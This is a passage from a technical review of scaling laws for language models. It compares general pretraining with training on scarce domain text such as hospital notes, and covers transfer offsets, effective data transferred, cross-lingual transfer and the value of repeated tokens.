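The clinical model learns only the abbreviation, and the general model learns only the fact. On clinical notes, not knowing the abbreviation raises the loss far more, because it comes up 500 times as often as the fact. A general corpus of 33 trillion tokens would contain 3,300 examples of the abbreviation, enough to learn it. The offset *k* would therefore shrink as general corpora grew and more abbreviations reached the threshold, but the part due to conventions that never appear in public text would remain. A model trained on both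 kinds of text would learn both the abbreviation and the fact from the start.

The basic theory treats skills as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises it for leaving out how skills build on each other. If skills do build on each other, general training has a further advantage. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023), models learned some skills, including three-digit addition, faster from a mixture of related skills than from the same amount of training on the one skill alone. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), networks trained on an artificial task with layered skills needed broad training to learn some of the narrow skills efficiently. By analogy, a model may need to understand ordinary accounts of heart failure before it can make sense of "ADHF". These experiments do not show how far the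 analogy holds for hospital notes.

The data-surface and separate-skills explanations may each be right for a different kind of data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes a mathematical model of datasets that produces separate subtasks under some conditions and one dominant surface under others. The paper's tests used only simulated data.

### Deriving the exponent from the statistics of language

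Neither explanation predicts the exponent for real text accurately. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict it from two measured properties of the text:

- The statistical link between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows. At a distance of *n* tokens, its strength is proportional to n^(−c).
- The next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. With *n* tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty is above its minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−g).

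In a corpus of *D* tokens, random variation in how often tokens appear together hides any correlation between them weaker than about 1/√D. If correlations weaken with distance *n* as n^(−c), a model can learn to use context only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2c)). More text extends that distance. If the loss above its minimum falls as n^(−g) when the model can use *n* tokens of context, it falls with corpus size as D^(−g/(2c)).

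The team measured *c* by counting pairs of tokens. They estimated *g* from the predictions of models trained on the same text, because counting every possible context would take far too much text. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values were g = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which give an exponent of 0.185. The values for a set of Wikipedia articles give an exponent of 0.141. Both predictions agreed with how loss fell as the team trained models on more text, with no further constants adjusted to fit. However, the largest corpora in the tests allowed models to use only a few tens of tokens of context, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for trillions of tokens and very long documents.

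Making the same measurements on a hospital archive, which would include training at least one model on it, would give an exponent for models trained only on notes. It would not give the multiplying constant *B* or show how much a model learns about notes from other text. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) similarly derives a law for model size from word frequencies, but its simplified model predicts each token from only the previous one.

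In *Meta-Scaling Laws*, Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast a scaling law for clinical text. They fitted a law to models trained on web text, then treated MIMIC-IV discharge summaries as a simplified version of that text, with the same grammar but a smaller vocabulary and more set phrases. They estimated how much information the simplification removes by comparing how far a standard file-compression program could shrink each corpus. They then checked the forecast against models trained on the summaries.

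Han and colleagues forecast an exponent of 0.321 for data and measured 0.325. They forecast a minimum loss of 4.00 and measured 4.41. The paper describes both forecasts as accurate to within 3%, but the second is off by about 9%, or 0.41 nats, which is enough to decide many comparisons between general and specialised models. Treating notes as simplified web text also leaves out the shorthand that notes contain and web text lacks. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when the target text contains information that the source does not.

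### A bound on error in a new domain

An older theory deals with transfer itself. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, trained on one domain (the source) and used on another (the target). Apart from a term for sampling error, they prove that

error on target ≤ error on source + ½ × distance between domains + λ

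The distance is large if two classifiers of the kind in use can disagree often in one domain and rarely in the other. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that kind can achieve across both domains. It is large when the same input needs different answers in each domain. "CP" on its own would be such an input, but a model given the rest of the note can usually work out which meaning applies.

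When the domains are close, the bound supports the second premise of the argument from scale, because reducing error on general text also lowers the limit on error in the field. For hospital notes, the bound is probably too loose to be useful. Researchers can estimate a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, and a hospital note is easy to tell from a web page. For a flexible model, the distance would be near its maximum of 2, so the bound would allow an error rate of 100%. A general model may still do well, because the bound gives only an upper limit. The bound also applies to yes-or-no classification, not next-token loss.

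Ben-David and colleagues also study training on both domains at once. The best weighting depends on the distance between the domains and the amount of data from each. With that weighting, their upper bound on error is never worse than the one for training on target data alone. This is a theoretical reason to expect a model trained on both general text and notes to do well.

Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, study when pretraining followed by fine-tuning improves the exponent itself. They use linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, and assume that the same underlying relation holds in both domains. Under certain conditions, the two-step method improves faster than training on either dataset alone, but only when the source dataset is smaller than the target dataset. Once the source dataset grows fast enough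 relative to the target dataset, training on source data alone achieves the best possible rate. This result favours the general model, but rare shorthand violates the assumption of a shared relation.

They also trained a small GPT-2 model on educational web pages and then on Python code. With the amount of web text fixed, the pretrained model had lower loss than a model trained only on code when there was little code, but the code-only model gradually caught up as the amount of code increased.

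### When a general model should win

The fitted laws and the offset can be combined in one example. Take two models of the same size, one trained on *G* tokens of general text and the other on *C* tokens of clinical notes, and test both on notes. The minimum loss and the loss due to model size are the same for both, so they cancel. What remains is:

- B / G^β + k for the general model
- B / C^β for the clinical model

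The general model wins if

k < B / C^β − B / G^β

The right-hand side is the largest offset that the general model can afford. For a general corpus of 2 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla constants give these values:

| Constants | Against 2 billion clinical tokens | Against 80 billion clinical tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as published (B = 410.7, β = 0.28) | 0.87 nats | 0.22 nats |
| Original, before rounding (β = 0.2849) | 0.79 nats | 0.19 nats |
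| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues (B = 2,085.4, β = 0.3658) | 0.76 nats | 0.15 nats |

With the refitted constants, the general model beats the MIMIC-sized model unless the mismatch between web text and clinical notes more than doubles the general model's perplexity. It also beats the model trained on 80 billion tokens unless the mismatch raises its perplexity by more than about 16%.

The same formula gives the amount of clinical text at which the two models would perform equally well. With the refitted constants, that amount is about 5.6 billion tokens for an offset of 0.5 nats, 28 billion for 0.25, and about 160 billion for 0.1. Reducing the offset fivefold therefore raises the estimate from a few times the size of MIMIC to twice the size of the NYU archive.

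These figures are only an illustration, because the constants come from web text. Han and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.325 on discharge summaries. This is between the original and refitted values, so the rate of improvement on notes may be similar, but *B* could be quite different. The example also treats *k* as fixed, although under the separate-skills theory it should shrink as general corpora grow.

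None of the theories gives a value of *k* for clinical notes, and comparisons of existing models give only a rough idea of it. *CardioLM* (2026) measures pseudo-perplexity before and after extra training on cardiology text. This metric is calculated by hiding each token in turn and predicting it from the words on both sides. In Czech, the median fell from 56.5 to 6.9 under one calculation method and from 22.7 to 3.2 under another, a difference of about 2 nats in both cases. In Italian it hardly changed, possibly because the starting model had already learned from translated medical abstracts. Pseudo-perplexity is not next-token loss, and further training on general text might have removed part of the Czech gap.

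## Experiments measuring how much domain text pretraining replaces

Besides estimating the offset *k*, researchers can measure the benefit of general pretraining by how much more text from the field a model would need to perform as well without it. This amount bears directly on the third premise of the argument from scale, that the field's text is scarce.

### Training on Python with and without pretraining

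Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used the programming language Python as their field. They collected 22 billion characters of code from public repositories, set 3% aside for testing and trained models on portions of the rest. Model sizes covered four orders of magnitude, and the team compared three kinds of training:

- Python only, starting from random weights.
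- 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles, then Python.
- Equal parts of such text and code in other programming languages, such as C, Java and JavaScript, then Python.

Every run continued until loss on unseen Python code stopped falling. The paper calls the Python stage fine-tuning, but that stage used no labels, so it was a form of continued pretraining. When Python data was scarce, increasing model size eventually stopped helping models trained from scratch but kept helping pretrained ones.

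To measure the benefit, Hernandez and colleagues defined the effective data transferred, D_T, which takes three steps to work out:

1. Train a pretrained model on D_F characters of Python and record its loss.
2. Find how many characters of Python a model of the same size needs to reach that loss from scratch.
3. Subtract D_F. The remainder is D_T, the Python that pretraining replaced.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, D_T was roughly a thousand times D_F. Across all the runs with little Python, the results followed a simple law:

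D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

*N* is the number of parameters, without embeddings, and the *k* here is a fitted multiplier, unrelated to the offset. The two kinds of pretraining gave these constants:

| Pretraining | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Because β was the same in both cases, the team suggested that it depends on the model's design and the target, not on the pretraining text. They read α as a measure of the distance between the pretraining text and the target, with a smaller value meaning they are closer.

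The law holds only in what the paper calls the low-data regime. For each model size, Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python it takes to bring the loss within 1% of what unlimited Python would give. A dataset counts as low-data if it is no more than a tenth of that amount. The threshold is higher for larger models, so a corpus can count as low-data for a large model but not for a small one.

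### A worked example

Take a model with one billion parameters, pretrained on text, and 10 million characters of domain data. That is about as much writing as 5,000 hospital notes of the average length at NYU. If the Python constants applied:

D_T = 19,000 × (10⁷)^0.18 × (10⁹)^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 18.2 × 2,630 ≈ 0.9 billion characters

Pretraining would replace about 0.9 billion characters of domain text, so it would multiply the dataset by about 90. The multiplier shrinks quickly as the dataset grows:

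| Domain data, characters | D_T after text | D_T ÷ D_F after text | D_T ÷ D_F after text and other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.4 billion | 4,000 | 17,000 |
| 1 million | 0.6 billion | 600 | 2,100 |
| 10 million | 0.9 billion | 90 | 260 |
| 100 million | 1.4 billion | 14 | 32 |

With α at 0.18, each tenfold increase in domain data raises D_T by only about 50%, so the ratio D_T ÷ D_F falls by a factor of 6.6. Most of what pretraining contributes is already present when there is little domain data.

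Model size has a stronger effect than the amount of domain data. A model ten times larger has 10^0.38, or 2.4, times as much effective data. Getting the same increase from domain data alone would take about 130 times as much, because 130^0.18 is also 2.4. Hernandez and colleagues round this to a hundredfold, since β is about twice α. With the constants for pretraining on text and other code, the equivalent increase in domain data is about 9,000-fold. A hospital with a few thousand notes might therefore gain more from a larger pretrained model than from any realistic effort to collect more notes. However, the comparison applies only in the low-data regime, and a hundredfold increase in data would often exceed it.

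MIMIC is probably too large for the law to be reliable with a billion-parameter model. Its 2 billion tokens come to perhaps 7 billion characters, and the formula estimates that pretraining replaces only 3 billion characters of domain text (D_T). Even so, the result suggests that pretraining multiplies the effective amount of data by very large factors only in fields with thousands of documents, not millions.

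### What the Python experiments leave open

The law does not show that a larger general corpus helps, because Hernandez and colleagues never varied the size of the pretraining corpus and the law has no term for it. In the worked example, 24 billion characters of text replace 0.9 billion characters of Python, or about 26 to 1. No run tested whether a second 24 billion characters would replace as much Python as the first. If the same rate held for any amount of text and for hospital notes, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would replace more than a trillion tokens of notes, about 16 times the NYU archive.

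Python was also the only target. The team considered it a fair example of a distant target, although Python code contains English in its comments and function names. They measured only loss and used training settings designed for ordinary text. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate warmup was complete.

Before any training on Python, models pretrained on a mixture of text and other programming languages had about ten times as much effective Python data as models pretrained on text alone. The team had expected a larger gain, and concluded that training on Python itself is much better than training on closely related languages. Journal articles may be related to hospital notes in a similar way, though the experiment cannot confirm this.

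Hernandez and colleagues also checked whether stray Python in the text corpus could explain the transfer. Before any Python training, their larger models did about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of that corpus. The team then added that much Python to the pretraining text. If stray code were the whole explanation, this effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold, so they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer. The added Python was also worth about three and a half times its own size, so even a small amount of a field's text in a general corpus may matter.

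### Varying the amount of pretraining

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tested the variable that the Python study had held fixed. Barnett took 15 saved copies of one model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, from points between 0.5 billion and 299 billion tokens into its pretraining on the Pile. He trained each copy further on 10 to 1,100 tokens from one of five datasets, for 750 runs in all, and fitted a formula from earlier work on images:

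L(p, f) = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here *p* is the number of pretraining steps, *f* is the number of domain tokens and *E* is the minimum loss. More pretraining shrinks the term A × p^−α toward zero but doesn't change *G*, the transfer gap. Only more domain text reduces the loss that *G* contributes, through the factor f^−β.

Barnett's fitted gaps ranged from 0.166 to 2.570. For a model that has already had the full pretraining and 1,100 domain tokens, the last two columns below use his constants to compare the improvement from unlimited further pretraining on the Pile with the improvement from ten times as much domain text.

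| Dataset | Fitted gap G | Saving from unlimited pretraining | Saving from tenfold domain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from an invented world | 2.570 | 0.02 nats | 0.27 nats |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.04 nats | 0.15 nats |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.595 | 0.04 nats | 0.07 nats |
| Genome of a domestic cat | 0.548 | 0.002 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.03 nats | 0.02 nats |

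For the invented biographies, another 10,000 tokens, or about 20 pages, would lower the loss far more than any amount of further pretraining. For the mathematics papers, pretraining still has a slight advantage. The last column goes beyond the range of the experiments, but the pattern agrees with Barnett's advice to spend money on collecting domain text when the gap is high and on pretraining when it is low. The best choice also depends on price, because a token of domain text can cost far more than a token of web text.

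A high gap for hospital notes would weaken the argument from scale, but the fitted gap does not simply measure how unfamiliar a text is. A textbook had a gap more than twice that of a cat's genome. Barnett attributes the genome's low gap to its lack of learnable structure, which leaves little for any training to improve. The Enron emails were in the Pile, yet they had a larger gap than mathematics papers published after the Pile was released.

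The domain datasets were also tiny, at most a few pages, and all the runs used the same model size. Barnett thinks larger models may have smaller gaps but did not test this.

Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, also varied the amount of pretraining, using models that learned English and Arabic first and French afterwards. They fitted a formula to models pretrained on 15 and 31 tokens per parameter, then used it to predict loss on French for models pretrained on 279 tokens per parameter. It was more accurate than a law that ignored the length of pretraining. The effect of general pretraining on loss in a later target domain therefore seems predictable, at least between major languages.

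A small study in finance found that domain text brings slow gains once a model has had general pretraining. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) reports on continued pretraining with up to 400 million tokens of US company filings, in which loss followed a power law with a shallow exponent. The paper attributes the slow improvement to the domain itself, though a study of one domain cannot confirm this. Company filings are public, so the starting models may have already learned much of their language. The paper also estimates that a model with 32 billion or 70 billion parameters would need several billion tokens for a similar relative improvement, but this forecast is weak because it extrapolates from only two model sizes, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

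### Predicting loss on one kind of text from another

Measuring effective data requires training a series of models from scratch on the field's text. Researchers can use less compute by taking models trained on general text, measuring their loss on both general text and the field's text, and fitting a curve to the pairs of losses.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, including web pages, mathematical text and a collection made up entirely of code. They then tested the models on the other datasets. For each pair, the losses followed this curve:

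L(field) ≈ K × (L(general) − E_general)^κ + E_transfer

E_general is the minimum loss on the general text. E_transfer is the loss that would remain on the field's text for a model that had learned the general text as well as possible. If *K* and κ both equal 1, the formula reduces to the constant offset that Kaplan and colleagues described, which here equals E_transfer − E_general.

Many pairs had values of κ close to 1. The main exceptions were models trained on text with little or no code and tested on pure code. For these, κ was above 1, so as loss on the general text approached its minimum, further reductions in it lowered the loss on code less and less. The curves also ended well above the loss that direct training on the target could reach, even for datasets as similar as two general mixtures of web text and other sources. This is evidence for a transfer gap over a much wider range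 of training than Barnett's.

The curves closely predicted the losses of six larger models, which had 3.3 billion parameters each and were trained with about 20 times as much computation as any model used to fit the curves.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found a way to estimate a scaling law for a new dataset with fewer training runs. A similar curve relates the losses of models trained on one dataset to those of models of the same size trained on as much text from another. Using all 88 runs on one dataset and only eight on a second, they estimated a scaling law for the second that explained at least 98.6% of the variation in loss. Laws fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45% and 97.5%. A team with access to hospital notes could use this method to estimate the scaling-law constants for clinical text from a few small models, instead of using the constants for web pages.

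Which curve a model follows depends mostly on its training text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved models, changing one feature at a time. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially. Model size, passage length and optimiser settings made almost no difference, and replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different design, made little.

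Some of their results show directly how large an offset can be. A 417-million-parameter model trained on educational web pages had a loss of 3.89 on the Pile, while a model of the same design trained on the Pile itself had a loss of 2.75. Both had processed about 8 billion tokens, so the difference of 1.14 nats comes from the kind of text. In the illustration based on the refitted Chinchilla constants, a general model could match a MIMIC-sized one only if its offset was at most 0.76 nats, which is less than this difference. On the educational pages, the Pile model's loss was only 0.42 nats higher than that of the model trained on them. The Pile model probably transferred better because the Pile covers more kinds of text.

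If this holds for clinical text, making a general model larger would move it along its curve toward a fixed limit. Developers would have to change what the corpus contains to lower that limit.

The finding may not extend to other kinds of medical data. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) trained over 120 models on 2.3 million heart recordings and tested them on recordings from other collections. Loss on the training collection again predicted loss on the others, but model design and training method mattered a great deal. On new clinical tasks, models trained without labels had up to 7.6 times the transfer efficiency of models trained with them. Most language models share the same training method, next-token prediction, which may be why data appears to be the deciding factor for them.

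### Transfer between languages

Languages make a useful test because researchers can choose pairs that are close or distant, and because many languages have little text. De Souza, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes*, applied the Python study's measure to ten languages. They pretrained models of 65 million parameters on about 6 billion bytes of a single language and then trained them on another. Working in bytes avoided the problem that a tokenizer made for one language splits another badly. With only 6 million bytes of Spanish, the results were:

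| Language of pretraining | Spanish replaced, in millions of bytes | Bytes of pretraining per byte replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 164 | 36 |
| English | 121 | 50 |
| Russian | 68 | 88 |
| Chinese | 50 | 119 |

Even pretraining on Chinese, which shares neither a script nor a language family with Spanish, replaced eight times as much Spanish text as the model later trained on. De Souza and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn something independent of any particular language. They suggest that about half of the benefit of pretraining on Portuguese may come from this general learning, although one target language is not enough to establish the proportion.

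The absolute amounts are less certain than the ranking. Six million bytes fill only about 11 of the team's training batches, so a model starting from scratch gets few weight updates. Its poor performance may make pretraining look more valuable than it is.

A much larger study fitted a law in which text in other languages has an explicit exchange rate. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of training tokens with an effective number:

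D_eff = D_target + τ₁D₁ + τ₂D₂ + τ₃D₃ + τ_other × D_other

D₁ to D₃ are the amounts of text in three other languages that appear often in the training mixture, and D_other is everything else. Each τ is the value of a token in that language relative to a token in the target language. The full version also discounts repeated text. In multilingual training, this law explained 98% of the variation in loss, compared with 64% for the ordinary Chinchilla formula. On held-out mixtures, it explained 82%. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) similarly combines the contributions of all the languages in a mixture into a single measure of transfer, and its predictions were also close to the measured losses on held-out mixtures.

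The *ATLAS* formula has no transfer gap, so it implies that as long as τ_other is above zero, enough text in other languages would bring loss on the target language down to its minimum. Barnett's results and the loss-to-loss curves suggest that it would not. The formula can still fit well over the range tested, but it is a poor guide to what happens when general text grows a thousandfold and the amount of target text stays fixed.

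Training on other languages can also hurt performance on the target language. Longpre and colleagues scored pairs of languages by training models on equal parts of both and measuring how much text these models needed to match one trained on the target alone. Zero means no transfer, and negative scores mean interference. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so most combinations did some harm when the target language had plenty of text. The team measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of their 38-by-38 table from other training results. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison.

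Part of the interference comes from the model's limited capacity, since all the languages share one set of weights. According to the fitted law, a developer who quadruples the number of languages needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total to keep the loss on each language unchanged. Each language needs 32% less text, because text in the other languages partly replaces it.

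Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, tested a way to add capacity that takes less computation. A mixture-of-experts model stores many blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few for each token (one, in this study). The team trained 64 configurations with up to 32 experts and 200 languages. Expanding from 12 languages to 200 raised the loss on the original 12, but with 32 experts the increase was 83% smaller than in a model without them. In one representative case, a model whose average loss had returned to its earlier level after the expansion was still worse than before on many of the original languages. A general model could likewise improve on average but fall behind in a minor field.

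### When training from scratch overtakes pretraining

Pretraining can hurt performance when text from the target domain is plentiful. In the Python study, one-million-parameter models given more than 100 million characters of Python did better when trained from scratch than when first pretrained on text. Small pretrained models never matched those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size could use. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, meaning that the weights settle during pretraining and then adapt poorly. They did not try to fix it with better training settings, and they warned that large models might behave differently.

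De Souza and colleagues saw the same effect in their 65-million-parameter models when the target language had 6 billion bytes of text. Longpre and colleagues found a crossover at a much larger scale. Among their 2-billion-parameter models, those that started from a multilingual model were better at first, but those trained from scratch on one language overtook them after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

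A formula by Liew and Kato (2025) allows for such a reversal. As *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) presents it, the loss due to limited text is

A × D′^(−α₁) × D^(−α₂ + α₃ log D′)

where *D* is the number of pretraining tokens and D′ the number of tokens in the later stage. If the constants are positive, the benefit of pretraining weakens as D′ grows. Once log D′ exceeds α₂/α₃, more pretraining raises the loss. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, a different law predicted new results better. The paper also found that loss changes little near the best division between general and specialised training, so a developer does not need to find the exact optimum.

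For clinical text, the crossover matters mainly for the largest archives. Longpre and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach it grows as model size to the power 1.65, so the number of tokens needed grows as model size to the power 0.65. If clinical notes behaved like a separate language, training from scratch with one pass through the NYU archive's 80 billion tokens would do better only for models below roughly 300 million to 800 million parameters. For MIMIC, the limit would be a few million parameters, smaller than any model in the study. The crossover would also shift with the length and content of general pretraining, and the estimate doesn't account for the effect of repeating text.

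## Experiments on repeating scarce text and mixing it with general text

The crossover estimates for clinical notes assume that a model trains on its domain corpus only once. Developers with a small corpus usually train on it several times, and they can also mix it with general text. Both practices let a model learn more from the same documents, so they change how far a specialised model falls behind a general one.

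### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on portions of C4. Some runs passed through the same text hundreds of times. The team assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives an effective number of tokens, meaning the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect:

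D_eff = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R\** is a fitted constant of 15.39. At that value, each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. D_eff then takes the place of *D* in the Chinchilla formula. For a corpus of 2 billion tokens, about the size of MIMIC, the law gives these values:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens |
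|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| 4 | 8 billion | 7.5 billion |
| 16 | 32 billion | 21 billion |
| 40 | 80 billion | 30 billion |
| No limit | No limit | 33 billion |

Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model that trained on 178 billion tokens once. Further passes bring worthwhile gains until about the sixteenth, and very little after that. Repeating 2 billion tokens, however many times, is never worth more than about 33 billion tokens of new text. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, reaching that maximum would lower the largest offset a general model trained on 2 trillion tokens could have without losing its advantage from 0.76 nats to about 0.23.

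The law limits the benefit of larger models in a similar way. Muennighoff and colleagues discount parameters beyond about one for every 20 unique tokens, the number that suits the text. These extra parameters lose their value faster than repeated tokens do. With 2 billion unique tokens, even an enormous model would count as having only about 640 million parameters.

These limits are somewhat uncertain. The formula explained 78% of the variation in loss across the 182 runs used to fit it. The team had already removed runs in which extra passes or parameters made the model worse, so the formula can predict that the loss will stop falling but not that it will start to rise.

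### When repetition starts to hurt

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. With standard settings, a 300-million-parameter model eventually overfitted as the number of passes increased, and its loss rose. Larger models hardly helped. Even after the team tuned the number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

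The remedy was much stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text. The method was weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. The best setting for the larger models was more than 30 times the usual one. With that change, loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43 nats, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained the standard way.

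Combining models helped further. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, varying only the starting weights and the order of the documents, and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters together had a lower loss than predicted for a single model of unlimited size. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size was 3.17 nats, and the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. This figure relies on several layers of extrapolation, but the team did train five models of 1.4 billion parameters, which together were equivalent to using 3.75 times as much text with the standard method. The standard method already included repeated passes over the text, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

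Running a group of models takes a lot of compute, but the group's output can be used to train a single model. The team generated text from eight combined models and trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The single model kept 83% of the improvement gained by combining the eight.

Some of these methods also work in continued pretraining, which is closer to what a hospital could afford. Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2, a general model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24% to 31% with another team's settings, to 36% with smaller batches and repeated passes, and to 41% with eight models combined. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings scored 39%. This suggests that developers can waste much of a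 small corpus by training on it carelessly. It doesn't show that 4 billion tokens are as good as 73 billion, because better settings might have improved the 73-billion-token model too. Extra weight decay did not help in this experiment.

Several 2026 studies have built overfitting into the scaling law itself. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the law is:

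L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U

Repeated tokens count in full in the third term, so they continue to lower the loss. The last term, with a fitted constant *P*, adds a penalty for each extra pass, which is larger when the model has more parameters per unique token. In the most detailed version of the law, each extra pass also adds a larger penalty than the one before.

When computation is plentiful, the new law leads to larger models and fewer passes over the data than the 2023 law. Lovelace and colleagues tested both laws with 500 million unique tokens and the same amount of computation. The 2023 law gave a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. The new law gave a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, which reached a lower perplexity of 17.7.

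Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly by comparing repeated runs with runs on fresh text. A token in a second pass was worth between 87% and 102% of a fresh one. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about 4 for one of 2 billion, roughly following

best number of passes ≈ 4.5 × (U / N)^0.51

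For a model with 1 billion parameters and a corpus the size of MIMIC, this gives about six passes. Under the 2023 formula, six passes are equivalent to about 11 billion fresh tokens, only a third of the formula's theoretical maximum.

Stronger regularisation would probably raise that number. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduces the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with heavy weight decay on 200 million tokens, and it did best after eight passes through them. The formula above would give fewer than two passes if extended to that case.

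Masking random tokens is another way to get more from each document. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models to predict the next token from both ordinary passages and masked copies. The masking makes it harder to rely on memorised details of a passage. When added to strong weight decay, it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. They also found that a shortage of text harms the performance of large models more than that of small ones, which the original Chinchilla formula does not account for.

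The harm from repetition also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained small models separately on seven sources and found that heavy repetition raised loss more for sources with a more predictable mix of tokens. Sixteen passes clearly harmed models trained on computer code but not those trained on books. Hospital notes may behave more like code because they contain many stock phrases, but none of these studies tested them.

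### Repeating a small corpus inside a larger mixture

All these experiments repeat everything the model trains on. A developer can instead repeat only the scarce text and fill the rest of the run with other material. Muennighoff and colleagues tried this with Python code as the other material, training models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens. Average performance on 19 language tasks did not fall when code replaced up to half of the ordinary text, but it dropped quickly at higher shares.

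In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed scarce text with general web text in more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, using models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. The scarce text was German, French or Swahili in some runs, and mathematical pages, scientific papers or Wikipedia in others. They limited the scarce text to between 10 million and 2.5 billion tokens, depending on the source, while the general text never ran out.

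They describe each run by its repetition factor:

r = h × D_total / D_target

D_total is the number of tokens in the whole run, *h* is the share that comes from the target field, and D_target is the number of unique tokens in the field's corpus. If 5% of a 600-billion-token run came from a corpus of 2 billion tokens, the model would process 30 billion tokens from the field, so *r* would be 30/2 = 15.

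The repetition factor *r* largely determined when overfitting began. For a given model, overfitting began at about the same *r* whether the German corpus was large or small, so a 20% share of German could be harmless with a large corpus but damaging with a small one. In the main experiments with German, the best *r* rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. In some runs with two small target corpora, it reached about 30. A wide range of values gave nearly the same loss, so *r* did not have to be chosen exactly.

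Larger models overfitted sooner and did best with fewer repetitions at a given length of training. They still reached a lower loss on the target text before overfitting began. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the longest runs was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares work out to roughly 20 repetitions, but the larger model's run was much longer and included far more English.

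To predict the loss, Sedova and colleagues count general and target text separately:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_T

The first part is the general text, all of it fresh. D_T is the effective amount of target text after a discount for repetition like the one in the 2023 law, and τ is the value of a target token relative to a general one. For a model of fixed size, the loss on the target field is then

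L = E + A / D_eff^α + γ × h

where γ is a fitted cost for giving the target text a larger share. As training continues, D_T approaches a limit, but the general part keeps growing. This is how the law accounts for the benefit of general text even after the target corpus has little left to teach.

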